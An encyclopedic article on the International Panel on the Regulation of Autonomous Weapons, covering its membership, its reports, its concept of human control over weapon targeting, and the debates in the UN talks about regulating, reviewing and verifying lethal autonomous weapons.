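# iPRAW, the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (2017–2022)

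## Who sat on the panel and how it worked

The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) was an independent group of experts from more than a dozen countries. From March 2017 to June 2022 it advised the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), though it had no official role in them. The German Federal Foreign Office funded the panel's work, and the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP), a Berlin research institute that advises the German parliament and government, coordinated it. Members met in private to work out recommendations, which they published and presented to diplomats in Geneva.

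### The weapons, the treaty and the law

LAWS are, roughly, weapons that pick out targets and attack them without a person deciding on each one. States had not agreed on a definition while the panel worked. In 2016 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over the laws of war, proposed one based on what the machine does, in which an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets "without human intervention". The panel broadly agreed with the ICRC in iPRAW's *Focus on Computational Methods in the Context of LAWS* (2017), but its later wording is based on how much control people have. iPRAW's *Focus on National Regulations on LAWS and Military AI* (2021) defines LAWS as weapons "without sufficient human control over the selection and engagement of targets" (to engage a target is to use force against it). A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself, for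 example, fits the ICRC's wording, but it fits iPRAW's only if the crew's supervision counts as insufficient.

SWP researchers used both approaches. Dahlmann and Dickow (2019), in *Präventive Regulierung autonomer Waffensysteme*, defined LAWS as weapons that need no human intervention to select and attack a target. Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs (2021), in *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle*, called human control the central element that separates LAWS from remote-controlled weapons.

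The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In a talk posted online by the Vienna disarmament centre VCDNP (2018), Angela Kane, formerly the UN's high representative for disarmament, explained that the CCW is a framework convention with five protocols and that states can add more. A rule on LAWS could therefore become a sixth protocol.

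States first discussed LAWS in the CCW at informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to every CCW member despite its name, and told it to "explore and agree on possible recommendations". *Crunch Time* (2019), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, says that financial problems then cut the two sessions planned for 2017 to one. That session ran from 13 to 17 November, when iPRAW was eight months old and had its second report ready for the delegates.

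The GGE decides by consensus, so a text passes only if no state objects. The usual defence of this rule is that a weapons treaty is worth little without the countries that build the weapons. University of Glasgow's *Shaping the global regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an account of research by the panel member Robin Geiß, reports that Germany also thought an effective ban would need the support of the states now developing such weapons. But the rule slows the group down. The *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) had to set apart the points that were not yet "ready for consensus". Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* (2021) records that the group could not agree on a report at all in 2021.

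International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report* notes that the GGE concluded at its 2017 session that IHL applies fully to all weapons, including LAWS. The dispute is therefore over how anyone could comply with IHL when using such a weapon. The principle of distinction requires attackers to distinguish combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to target only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires commanders to take precautions in attack, which include verifying the target, choosing means that spare civilians as far as feasible, and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Article 36 of the same protocol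 requires states to check the legality of every new weapon before fielding it.

All of this requires judgment, and the right answer can change within seconds. A soldier who surrenders or lies wounded is no longer a lawful target, and iPRAW thought such cases were very hard for the software of 2017 to handle.

### Organisers and money

In 2017, SWP organised the panel jointly with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), an American laboratory that does much of its work for the US military. Ian MacLeod of APL opened a side event in Geneva on 9 April 2018 by presenting the panel's third report, *Focus on the Human-Machine Relations in LAWS* (2018), according to Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018). By August 2021, the panel named SWP as its only organiser.

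The German Foreign Office supported the panel throughout. In both 2017 and 2021 the panel printed a disclaimer that its views and findings did not reflect the official position of the German government or any other. It also stressed that it was independent of the GGE. The disclaimer covers the panel's conclusions but not the ministry's role in its origin. According to the University of Glasgow, SWP set the panel up "in collaboration with" the Foreign Office. Geiß had already worked for the ministry in 2016, when he was commissioned to edit a volume of expert statements on LAWS that went to all 124 CCW member states on its behalf. This doesn't prove that anyone in the German government steered the findings, but it does mean that a government with a position in the talks helped decide that the panel should exist.

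### The members

The panel listed twenty names in November 2017, including five employees of the organisers. Three came from SWP: Marcel Dickow, the head of its international security division; Anja Dahlmann; and Lena Strauß, a research assistant. MacLeod and Erin Hahn came from APL. Dickow, a physicist by training, was the coordinator, according to his re:publica speaker page, and Dahlmann was the principal researcher, according to her European Leadership Network page.

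The other fifteen members were outsiders from several continents. Vadim Kozyulin worked at the PIR Center, a Moscow think tank. Dong Lin was a researcher at the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, which belongs to the Chinese armed forces. Liran Antebi came from the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, Shashank Reddy from Carnegie India in New Delhi, Heigo Sato from Takushoku University in Tokyo and Thompson Chengeta from the University of Pretoria. The engineers included David Hyunchul Shim of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology and AJung Moon of the Open Roboethics Institute in Canada. The panel listed its members' fields as natural science, engineering, law, ethics, political science and military operational analysis, and Digital Watch also mentioned former military personnel.

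Going by the addresses on the list, five members worked in Germany and four in the United States, so these two countries held nearly half of the seats. Australia, Canada, China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea and Sweden had one each. Nobody on the list worked in Latin America or in an Arab country, although Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Egypt were among the states calling for a ban by 2019. The panel claimed to represent "the diversity of views" on autonomy in weapons, but it covered countries with advanced arms industries better than the countries that most wanted a ban.

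The panel nevertheless included advocates of a ban. Several members were also active in the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of academics that co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign. Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University in Munich posted ICRAC's memorandum for GGE delegates in November 2017, the same month iPRAW printed his name. Peter Asaro of the New School in New York spoke for ICRAC (2025) at UN consultations years later. Denise Garcia of Northeastern University is ICRAC's vice-chair, according to the author's note to Garcia's *The AI Military Race*. Chengeta is one of ICRAC's legal experts and a spokesperson for the campaign, according to HCSS's *GC REAIM Commissioner*. The evidence for Asaro, Garcia and Chengeta dates from after the panel's early years, so it does not show what they believed in 2017. Still, the panel was not a group of like-minded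 people, since these members sat alongside staff of an American defence laboratory and a researcher from a Chinese military university.

The membership had changed by 2021, but it is hard to say by how much because the panel no longer attached a list of members to its report. Four names appear in that year's study of national rules. Kozyulin and Sato were on the original list, while Binxin Zhang, who wrote on China, and Lydia Wachs, who covered Germany, the European Union and the United States, were new. Zhang had taught international law at Xiamen University and worked as a legal officer for the ICRC, according to the Global Governance Forum's page on her. Garcia stayed from 2017 to 2022. Chengeta was still a member after he moved to the University of Southampton, according to the Forum on the Arms Trade's page on him. In February 2021, the UN secretary-general appointed Geiß director of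 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research.

Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan, a lawyer at SWP specializing in humanitarian law, later became head of the project, according to Völkerrechtsblog's page on her. A physicist had coordinated the panel's early work on technology.

### Meetings, confidentiality and consensus

The 2017 plan was for seven meetings over two years, each lasting two and a half days, all at SWP in Berlin. Members promised to attend every meeting and to continue their discussions in between, when the panel would draft and publish papers with the recommendations they had agreed on. The third meeting, on computational methods (the panel's term for what most people call artificial intelligence), took place in October 2017, and the report on it came out the following month. Dong Lin and Kelvin Wong, of the defence publisher IHS Janes in Singapore, missed that meeting.

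Discussion followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The panel also forbade photographs and recordings at its meetings and, in the 2017 version of its rules, all social media activity. Members could talk publicly about their own views, but questions about official iPRAW positions had to go to a steering group.

The members aimed for consensus on substance but did not promise it. In iPRAW's 2017 report, they said they would "highlight the major threads of debate" where necessary, which left room for them to disagree in print.

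This procedure allowed a researcher at a military university in China or an institute in Moscow to concede a point in Berlin without reading it under their own name the next day. Agreement among people from so many camps also gave some indication of whether a sentence might be accepted in Geneva. That indication was limited because members spoke for themselves and not for their governments, so Kozyulin's agreement was not evidence that Russia agreed.

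Readers who find "the panel believes" in a report cannot tell who resisted the conclusion, how strongly, or what the others gave up to win them over. A weak phrase may reflect doubt among all twenty members or the stubbornness of two. Dahlmann and Dickow of SWP edited the first report, *Focus on Technology and Application of Autonomous Weapons* (2017), but most later papers carry only the panel's name, so individual authorship is unclear too. The 2021 study of national rules is an exception: it credits each country's research to a named member.

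In 2021 the panel still used the Chatham House Rule and sought consensus, but it no longer specified how many meetings it would hold, how long they would last or where they would take place.

### From two years to five

The panel expected to complete its work by the end of 2018, and iPRAW's *Concluding Report* (2018), with recommendations to the GGE, appeared that December. But the panel remained active. A speaker for iPRAW addressed the GGE in 2019, and in August of that year the panel published iPRAW's *Focus on Human Control* (2019) as number five in its report series. By 2021 it was giving June 2022 as its end date, without explaining the change.

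The panel most likely continued after 2018 because the GGE was still meeting, and the panel had tied its work to the GGE's mandate from the beginning. Part of the original programme was also unfinished. The panel had planned a working document on each of six topics, including IHL and "risks and opportunities", but published only four numbered reports before the concluding one. The fourth was *Focus on Ethical Implications for a Regulation of LAWS* (2018). The report of August 2019 covered the legal side.

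The panel's work after 2018 was closer to practical rule-making. It issued short papers such as *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), *LAWS and Export Control Regimes* (2020) and *A Path towards the Regulation of LAWS* (2020). In 2021 it revised its advice to the GGE in *Building Blocks for a Regulation of LAWS and Human Control*. The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, Hoffberger-Pippan's later employer, lists this paper among her publications.

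| Date | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | *Focus on Technology and Application of Autonomous Weapons* (Report 1) | Technology, military use and elements of a definition |
| November 2017 | *Focus on Computational Methods in the Context of LAWS* (Report 2) | Machine learning and its limits in targeting |
| 2018, by April | *Focus on the Human-Machine Relations in LAWS* (Report 3) | Autonomy and human control |
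| 2018 | *Focus on Ethical Implications for a Regulation of LAWS* (Report 4) | Ethics and human control |
| December 2018 | *Concluding Report* | Recommendations to the GGE |
| 2019 | Statement to the GGE | The human element in the use of force |
| 2019 | *Verifying LAWS Regulation* | Checking compliance with a binding treaty |
| August 2019 | *Focus on Human Control* (Report 5) | Human control and the requirements of IHL |
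| April 2020 | *LAWS and Export Control Regimes* | Export controls on weapons and components |
| 2020 | *A Path towards the Regulation of LAWS* | Steps towards regulation within the CCW |
| 2021 | *Building Blocks for a Regulation of LAWS and Human Control* | Revised advice on what rules should contain |
| August 2021 | *Focus on National Regulations on LAWS and Military AI* | Rules in China, Japan, Russia, the US, and Germany with the EU |

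No successor panel seems to have followed in 2022, although advice was still needed. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reported that the GGE was still at work in September 2025, two years into a new three-year mandate. Former members took part in the debate through different organizations: Geiß through the UN's research institute, Asaro and Garcia through ICRAC, and Chengeta as a commissioner of GC REAIM, an international commission on military AI. Hoffberger-Pippan continued her arms control work in Frankfurt, according to the University of Giessen.

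## What iPRAW meant by human control

iPRAW started from a description of how armed forces choose and strike targets. In its second report, of November 2017, iPRAW borrowed the six-step cycle that the US military follows when a target appears during an operation. Someone searches an area for anything that fits the commander's criteria (find), identifies, locates and ranks the candidates (fix) and keeps sensors on the chosen one (track). Someone then picks a weapon and an intended effect and gets approval, which involves checking the likely harm to civilians and the list of places that forces may not strike (target). The strike follows (engage), and a review of its effects helps to decide whether to strike again (assess).

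The ICRC's definition names only two "critical functions", selecting targets and attacking them, although it counts searching, identifying and tracking as parts of selection. The panel saw important decisions in all six steps, while much of the debate had narrowed to the fourth and fifth. During the fix step, someone has to judge what a vehicle is doing in an area and whether it matters militarily. That judgment is easier for the crew of a ship under missile attack than for a patrol in a city. Someone also has to notice, during the assess step, whether a soldier who survived the first strike is wounded or trying to surrender.

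Assistance systems give another reason to look beyond the two critical functions, according to *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the English edition of Dahlmann and Dickow's 2019 study. These systems filter sensor data and offer the operator a few options. A person still chooses the target and fires, so neither critical function is autonomous, but the filtering has already determined which options that person has.

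### Why the panel distrusted the software

The 2017 report's main technical argument is that an error in one step of the targeting cycle can carry through to later steps. Suppose that software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier in the fix step. Even if the tracking then works perfectly, it will follow a bus, and the estimate of civilian harm in the next step will assume a troop carrier. To use invented numbers, if software got each of the five steps up to the strike right 95 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, only about 77 percent of attacks would go right. At 99 percent per step, about 95 percent would. Real errors are not independent, and a later step can also catch an earlier mistake, which is one reason the panel wanted a well-informed person in the cycle.

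iPRAW was also concerned about training data. In supervised learning, people label examples, such as photographs of tanks, and an algorithm adjusts a statistical model until it reproduces the labels. The model's performance depends on how closely those examples resemble what it encounters later. iPRAW gave the example of a network trained on North American birds and then shown penguins in Antarctica. Its answers will be unpredictable, however large and accurate the training set was. Armies have difficulty getting representative data because they cannot collect it from future wars and, as Dahlmann and Dickow note, civilian life supplies little of what they need. Letting a weapon continue learning after deployment would help it adapt, but its behaviour would then depend on what it encountered.

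The panel also described a paradox. Commanders need a weapon to behave predictably, both for military reasons and because nobody can judge whether an attack is lawful without some idea of what the weapon will do. But an enemy who learns how the weapon responds to a given input can supply that input. For example, an enemy who knows that the weapon looks for a certain heat pattern can fake the pattern, or place it next to a school.

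The panel concluded from these uncertainties that LAWS create a new risk for compliance with the "precautionary principle". Its legal reasoning here is loose. It treated the duty to take precautions in attack as an application of a broader principle, best known from environmental law, that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to prevent harm. Article 57 sets a less demanding standard, requiring commanders to take feasible precautions.

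Several of the report's claims about AI are out of date. The panel repeated doubts that deep learning would keep improving with scale, but it has kept improving. The panel expected time-critical uses to remain difficult for some time because the methods needed so much computing power, but processors small enough for a drone now run image recognition in flight. It wrote that even moderate face recognition takes thousands or millions of labelled images, but current models learn mostly from unlabelled data and can describe kinds of scenes that nobody labelled for them.

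Much of the argument still holds despite this. Better software makes fewer errors at each step, but the remaining errors still affect later steps. Broader training makes the penguin problem rarer, but an enemy has a strong incentive to create situations that the training data did not contain. The paradox of predictability hardly depends on the state of the technology. The panel's confidence that "inherent limitations" rule out machine judgment has held up less well. It was based largely on the methods of 2017, so it is a poor basis for a permanent rule.

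### Boxed autonomy

One way to reduce the supervision a weapon needs is to restrict where and when it may act by itself, which the panel called boxed autonomy. A commander might release a weapon over one valley for two hours, or only against ships in a stretch of open sea, after checking that no civilians are there.

iPRAW doubted that this was enough, because the check goes out of date. Civilians can walk into the valley, and soldiers already in it can surrender or be too badly hurt to fight. The weapon would have to detect these changes and respond to them, and the panel did not believe that the methods of the time could do so. A box might therefore give commanders a false sense of security. If the weapon could reliably tell a surrendering soldier from a fighting one, the box would be much less necessary in the first place.

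The strength of this objection depends on the size of the box. In FUNAG's *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the proceedings of a meeting that Brazil hosted in February 2020, Elizabeth Minor and Richard Moyes give figures for two existing munitions. The BONUS artillery shell releases two submunitions, which search about 32,000 square metres for the heat and shape of military vehicles. The CBU-97 bomb releases 40 submunitions, which cover at least 61,000 square metres. Both munitions search briefly, soon after a person has fired them, so little can change in that time, but more can change while a weapon patrols a district for a day.

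In its 2019 statement to the GGE, iPRAW added that limits of time and space may contain a weapon's harmful effects but do not make the system itself more predictable. But Yokoyama Daiki of Japan's foreign ministry told the Rio seminar of a view that such limits help keep weapons predictable and reliable, and *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* also links control of the context to greater predictability. The disagreement is partly about wording. The panel is right about the system, because limits of time and space do not change its software. But an area of open sea contains fewer things that the software could misread, so a commander can predict the outcome there with more confidence than in a town.

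### Situational understanding and the option to intervene

The panel presented its own concept in Geneva in April 2018, with its third report. According to Digital Watch, Dickow argued that a machine function technically switches between automated and manual modes rather than having a sliding scale of autonomy. The control that people have, however, can vary. Control consists of understanding the situation and being able to intervene. Each depends on both the weapon's design and the procedures people follow when using it.

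| | Control by design | Control in use |
|---|---|---|
| Situational understanding | An interface that shows the surroundings and the state of the weapon, and lets the operator see why the system produced a given result | Procedures for watching the area and the weapon during the operation, so that someone learns of a surrender, a malfunction or a hack in time |
| Option to intervene | Controls that let a person take over, and failure modes that halt the use of force at once and make clear what the operator must do | Limits that the commander sets beforehand, and a person with the time and authority to review the legal assessment and stop the attack |

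iPRAW told the GGE in 2019 that the operator does not have to understand the software, and that the concept also works where several people share authority over an attack. According to the abstract of iPRAW's third report, the purpose of control is to make what happens reflect the operator's intention. Only then can anyone hold the operator legally accountable and ethically responsible for it.

The 2019 statement uses an example to explain why the panel preferred to talk about control instead of autonomy. In it, two defensive systems select and engage targets without human intervention. The first shoots down incoming munitions. The second also fires back at the place they came from. iPRAW thought that a suitable design and continued supervision after activation could be enough for the interceptions, but that a person would have to understand the situation at the source of the fire and make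 a legal judgment before the system counterattacks. The launcher might be in the courtyard of a hospital, and the incoming rocket's path would not reveal that.

Both systems have the same function, so a definition based on function cannot distinguish them. The panel concluded that trying to distinguish automation from autonomy risked becoming a distraction, and urged the GGE to describe minimum requirements for human control instead.

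The interceptor is a good example, but a harder case than it looks. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as missiles, killing three airmen. People were supervising the batteries, but they had very little time and tended to trust the display. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey draws on the psychology of human reasoning to ask which levels of supervision can make control lawful. By that standard, a supervisor's presence is little evidence of adequate control. The panel's own requirement of enough time and information supports the same conclusion, and would be hard to meet for a system that has seconds to react.

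Some delegations had suggested that more human control could make weapons less precise. The panel replied that it used "precision" to mean hitting a target that someone has already defined. Whether a machine also chooses targets better is a separate question, and iPRAW asked states for examples of autonomy improving that choice. It added that automated functions can strengthen human control by giving operators more frequent updates and more chances to step in.

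### Dignity, and when an attack begins

The argument so far depends on what machines do badly, so it weakens as they improve. The panel could also base the case for human control on ethics. According to the catalogue entry for iPRAW, its fourth report dealt with how ethical considerations affect the principle of human control, and human dignity was one of its subjects. Dahlmann and Dickow make a version of the dignity argument under their own names. They write that a robot does not understand what it means to kill a human being, so the person it selects becomes a data point, a mere object. They think this violates the victim's dignity and that no technical improvement can fix it.

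*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends putting this argument first for the same reason, arguing that it is less open to "technological fixes" than the argument from distinction. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, disputes the argument and complains that opponents of these weapons often use dignity as a "conversation stopper". The post applies several philosophical accounts of dignity to the case against autonomous weapons and finds that the resulting arguments either fail to justify a ban or have implications that few people would accept.

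An artillery shell does not understand death either, and most people do not think shells violate dignity any more than rifles do. A defender of the dignity argument has to reply that with a shell, a person decided to kill. The argument then depends on what counts as a person's decision and how long before the strike someone can make it.

The panel took up that question from the legal side in its fifth report, of August 2019, which examined the link between human decisions and the legal concept of "attack". Dahlmann summarised the reasoning in a chapter drawn from the report for the Rio seminar. In this account, the last necessary human decision on selecting and engaging a target matters most, and it need not coincide with launching or activating the weapon. With a remote-controlled drone, that decision comes just before the missile is fired, but with an autonomous weapon it may come hours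 earlier.

An early decision causes two problems. First, the commander may approve only a class of targets, such as armoured vehicles of a certain type, and not the particular vehicle that the weapon later hits. Minor and Moyes raise a related question in the FUNAG volume, asking when it becomes unreasonable to treat a scattered group of vehicles as one target. Second, the situation may change before the strike, so that the original judgment about proportionality no longer holds.

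Where the attack begins also affects how much the law requires. Distinction and proportionality bind the people who plan an attack, but Dahlmann points out that once it is under way, these obligations depend partly on what is feasible. A state could therefore argue that the attack began when the weapon was last in radio contact, and that nothing more was feasible after that. The panel answered that precautions remain feasible if the operator has enough situational understanding and can intervene. In effect, this turns a legal duty into a design requirement, and designers should not be able to avoid the duty by building a weapon that nobody can call back.

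### The SIPRI and Red Cross scheme

In June 2020 the Stockholm institute and the Red Cross published a joint report on what type and degree of human control the law, ethics and military practice require (SIPRI, 2020). It was based partly on a two-day workshop with experts the year before. The scheme associated with the report has three kinds of measures. Some limit the weapon itself, for example the types of targets it may attack or how long it may operate. Others control the environment, for example by keeping civilians out of the area. The rest concern how people interact with the weapon during use, chiefly how they supervise it and whether they can intervene. Two years later UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute, described these as the three main forms of control to emerge from the debate.

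The third kind is very close to iPRAW's concept. In an August 2019 working paper, the ICRC (2019) had already written that a supervisor needs situational awareness, enough time to intervene and a mechanism for doing so, such as a communication link. In April 2018, iPRAW had named situational awareness and a mechanism for intervening as its two basic elements, and it treated time as part of a proper design.

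The other two kinds of measures resemble boxed autonomy. SIPRI and the Red Cross count limits on the weapon and its surroundings as forms of human control in themselves. iPRAW accepted that such limits are useful but made understanding and intervention its minimum. Controlling the environment does answer one of the panel's objections to the box, because a fence or a guarded zone keeps civilians out, unlike a line on a map. But it does not protect enemy soldiers, who are in the area as the weapon's intended targets and may surrender at any moment.

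The three-part scheme is probably easier to turn into rules. An inspector can check a time limit or a list of permitted targets more easily than whether someone's understanding is "sufficient".

### Is the concept too vague to be law?

Weapons treaties have usually banned recognisable objects, such as blinding lasers. For LAWS, most advocates instead want what Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink*, describes as a positive obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. The value of such an obligation depends on what it requires. China complained in 2018 that such concepts "are rather general and should be further elaborated and clarified" (quoted in Amoroso and Tamburrini, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, 2019).

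iPRAW did not try to remove the dependence on context. In Dahlmann's summary of the fifth report, one level of control for all cases will most likely be out of reach, because there are too many combinations of weapons, surroundings and missions. A regulation should state general requirements, and users should work out the details for each case, as they already do under humanitarian law. The panel encouraged states to develop and share examples of how to put control by design and control in use into practice.

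The comparison with existing law is fair, because armed forces apply the rule of proportionality even though nobody has put a number on "excessive" civilian harm. McFarland notes in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* that humanitarian law prescribes no particular degree of intervention. McFarland derives one limit from that law, which is that people must be able to intervene enough to meet their legal duties in the operation. That standard also depends on context.

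But the comparison works better for control in use than for control by design. A commander can look at the valley before deciding how closely to watch the weapon, while an engineer has to settle the interface and the communication link years earlier, without knowing where the weapon will be used. The engineer therefore needs a minimum that holds everywhere. The panel's two elements offered one, but the panel left some doubt about how firm that minimum was. Digital Watch reported that the lowest of the options Dickow and Dahlmann presented in 2018 was boxed autonomy, with no immediate situational understanding and no immediate option to intervene. The panel had criticised boxed autonomy in 2017, but in 2019 it granted that a box can reduce harm. A navy that wanted to send an armed underwater drone out of radio contact could find some support in these statements.

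Amoroso and Tamburrini, who wrote for ICRAC, show how a rule can still take context into account. They adapt five levels of control from Sharkey. At the first, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, the program selects the target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, the program selects and attacks while a person supervises and can stop it. At the fifth, nobody is involved after activation. Under their proposal, the first two levels are the default for every weapon. States may agree on exceptions in the form of "if-then" rules, but no exception may permit the fifth level.

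One exception would allow the third level for targets that planners had identified in advance. Another would allow the fourth for systems that defend bases or vehicles with people in them, such as the American Phalanx gun or Israel's Iron Dome. Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering, swarming or learned decision-making, would always count in favour of stricter control.

Of the panel's two defensive systems, this scheme would let the interceptor operate under supervision if it protects people. For the counterattack, it would normally require a person to choose the target. This matches iPRAW's own judgment and does not let the weapon's owner decide how much control is needed. But states would have to negotiate every exception, which is slow under the GGE's consensus rule.

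## The rules iPRAW proposed

iPRAW told the GGE in 2019 that "inaction is not a viable option." It argued that autonomous weapons raised legal, ethical and political questions too far-reaching to ignore, and that national weapon reviews alone could not answer them. The panel wanted states to regulate whether and how anyone develops LAWS, and to base any policy on human control.

### Is existing law enough?

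Several governments saw no need for new rules. UNA-UK, the British association that supports the United Nations, reported that in 2018 Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States "strongly opposed" any work towards a treaty, a political declaration or other new measures. Britain also held that existing law was sufficient, but its diplomats were willing to discuss how to ensure human control. According to a United Nations (2019) summary of that year's GGE debate, some delegations still thought IHL could deal with any challenge from LAWS.

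Opponents of a ban argue that IHL already covers every weapon, including those not yet invented. Whatever technology a weapon uses, a commander may not use it in a town if it cannot be expected to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Weapon reviews are supposed to stop unlawful designs before they are used. According to iPRAW's 2021 survey of national rules, Russia told the GGE that its testers assess prototypes for distinction and excessive damage. The United States said that commanders authorise force based on their understanding of the situation, the weapon's tested performance and the established tactics for using it, and that they remain accountable for the result. Some delegations also argued that autonomy makes attacks more precise, in which case a ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

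Dickow (2019), the panel's coordinator, answered part of this argument in *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Sitzung des Unterausschusses Rüstungskontrolle*, his written evidence to a subcommittee of the German parliament. He pointed out that IHL does not say explicitly how people must reach the judgments it requires. He thought it a mistake to look only at whether an attack had a lawful result, because the legal judgment depends on a person who understands the context. A weapon might hit a lawful target even though nobody had considered whether civilians were nearby. A duty of human control would require someone to consider this.

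Opponents of the status quo also pointed to earlier weapons treaties. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* records the argument that IHL had not been enough for cluster munitions, which needed their own treaty. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, so governments satisfied with existing law will not find the example persuasive. The ICRC (2026) cites two bans adopted before the weapons were widely used: the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 on certain exploding bullets and the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. It wants a new instrument to prohibit autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. Such a ban would be harder to apply than the one on blinding lasers, because someone would have to decide how much understanding is sufficient.

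The two sides therefore disagree about whether each state should go on judging its own weapons by standards it mostly sets itself.

### Why weapon reviews fall short

A weapon review can restrict how a design is used, as well as approve or reject it. According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), American reviewers ask, among other things, whether a weapon is inherently indiscriminate in its normal or intended use. They can then attach conditions or restrictions, which may become part of the rules of engagement and of soldiers' training. For example, a reviewer could approve an autonomous weapon for use at sea but forbid it in towns.

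iPRAW notes that the German and American procedures consider only a weapon's usual and intended uses, not every possible use. This is reasonable for a rifle, but a software update can change what an autonomous weapon does without changing its appearance. Unless the state repeats the review after each important update, the approval applies only to an earlier version of the weapon.

Testing is also a problem. Dickow warned that systems trained on large amounts of data leave uncertainties that even extensive tests cannot remove. The panel's survey quotes a 2019 study for the US Congress by Danielle Tarraf and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, which found that methods for testing AI were "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety" of its applications. To be 95 percent confident that a system makes a certain error less than once in a thousand attempts, a tester needs about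 3,000 trials without that error. Even then, the result holds only for conditions like those of the trials.

The panel still considered weapon reviews useful. It recommended that states share their review methods, examine training data as well as the finished weapon, and commission independent assessments of their procedures. Japan had proposed including reviews in the CCW's annual reporting. This would let governments compare procedures, although states would be unlikely to publish test results that reveal a weapon's weaknesses.

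### From a principle to a treaty

iPRAW summarised its recommended steps towards regulation within the CCW in *A Path towards the Regulation of LAWS*, a four-page paper of 2020. The thirty-page *Building Blocks* followed in July 2021. In it, iPRAW divided the task into three blocks: the challenges that a regulation should address, the human element at its core, and the elements of a "normative and operational framework".

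According to the panel's survey, published a month later, states had raised legal, ethical and security challenges. They worried about compliance with IHL, leaving decisions on killing to machines, arms races, strategic stability and terrorists acquiring the technology. Human control addresses the legal and ethical worries most directly. It helps less with an arms race, because states can compete just as hard to build weapons that people control. Involving a person in the decision may still slow escalation.

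The phrase "normative and operational framework" came from the GGE. Diplomats with opposing aims could accept it because a framework might be a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines. iPRAW was similarly flexible about legal form, counting both new legal instruments and the application of existing law as possible approaches to regulation. Its papers discuss measures of very different strength.

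| Measure in the panel's papers | Kind of rule |
|---|---|
| Maintain human control over the use of force | Positive duty, for example in a binding CCW protocol |
| Do not develop, procure or use LAWS | Prohibition, which a treaty could combine with the positive duty |
| Consider human control before licensing an export | National law, guided by lists that groups of states agree on |
| Share methods for weapon reviews, rules of engagement and training | Voluntary cooperation |
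| Attach conditions to the use of open-source software | Licence terms set by developers |

The panel defined LAWS as weapons without sufficient human control, so a state that always maintains such control has no LAWS. The duty and the prohibition therefore largely require the same thing. The choice between them still matters in practice, because a prohibition suggests a list of forbidden objects, while a duty also covers what soldiers do with a permitted weapon.

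Dickow suggested that a treaty could make that duty more specific by forbidding a weapon to complete certain steps of the targeting cycle without human intervention. This would prevent it from running through the whole cycle faster than a person can follow. The effect would depend on which steps the treaty named. Requiring a person to approve every engagement would often make guns that defend ships against missiles react too late. But if a person had to intervene only in the search for targets, the weapon could still choose and attack one by itself. Dickow did not want to exempt defensive systems as a class, because their surroundings differ so much. He also held that human control must continue after the weapon is switched on.

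The word "lethal" is another difficulty, because a narrow reading could exclude a weapon that its owner says is for disabling vehicles, even if there are people inside. iPRAW did not exclude rules on non-lethal force, and Sauer cites the ban on blinding lasers to show that such force can also be unacceptable. SWP (2022) criticised France and Germany for still limiting their proposals to lethal systems.

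Dickow thought Germany could act before a treaty was agreed. He recommended that the Bundestag call for national guidelines on human control, which diplomats could present in Geneva as an example of good practice. State-funded defence research would have to follow the guidelines. He also urged the government to submit its own draft to the GGE before the CCW's review conference in 2021. In July 2022, SWP was still discussing what a German national position could include.

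### What could an inspector check?

iPRAW published *Verifying LAWS Regulation* in 2019 to inform policy makers about the difficulties of checking compliance with a binding rule, and about possible solutions. The four-page paper did not propose an inspection regime.

An inspector looking at two drones of the same model could not tell if one sends pictures to an operator and waits for an order to fire, while the other fires as soon as its software recognises a target. Reading the code might reveal the difference, but few armed forces would hand over the software of a weapon in service, and they could install another version after the inspector left. ICRAC (2018) therefore suggested starting with a declaration in which states give up fully autonomous weapons, and adding more detailed limits as understanding of the technology improves. It expected large programmes to be hard for states to hide.

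An article in Lawfare proposes a more radical rule than iPRAW's, a ban on all armed vehicles without a crew on board. Inspectors could then look for bomb bays, guns, or attachment points under the wings. This rule would be much easier to verify, but it would also ban remotely piloted drones, which many armed forces already rely on and few would give up for better verification.

iPRAW's concept does give inspectors some things to examine. They could check whether a control station shows the operator the target area, whether the communication link works in both directions, and whether a stop command actually halts an attack. They could also read training manuals and ask how many weapons one person supervises. This would establish that a force is able to exercise control. It would not establish that anyone did so in a particular attack, which is the harder half of the problem because the panel's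 standard also covers use.

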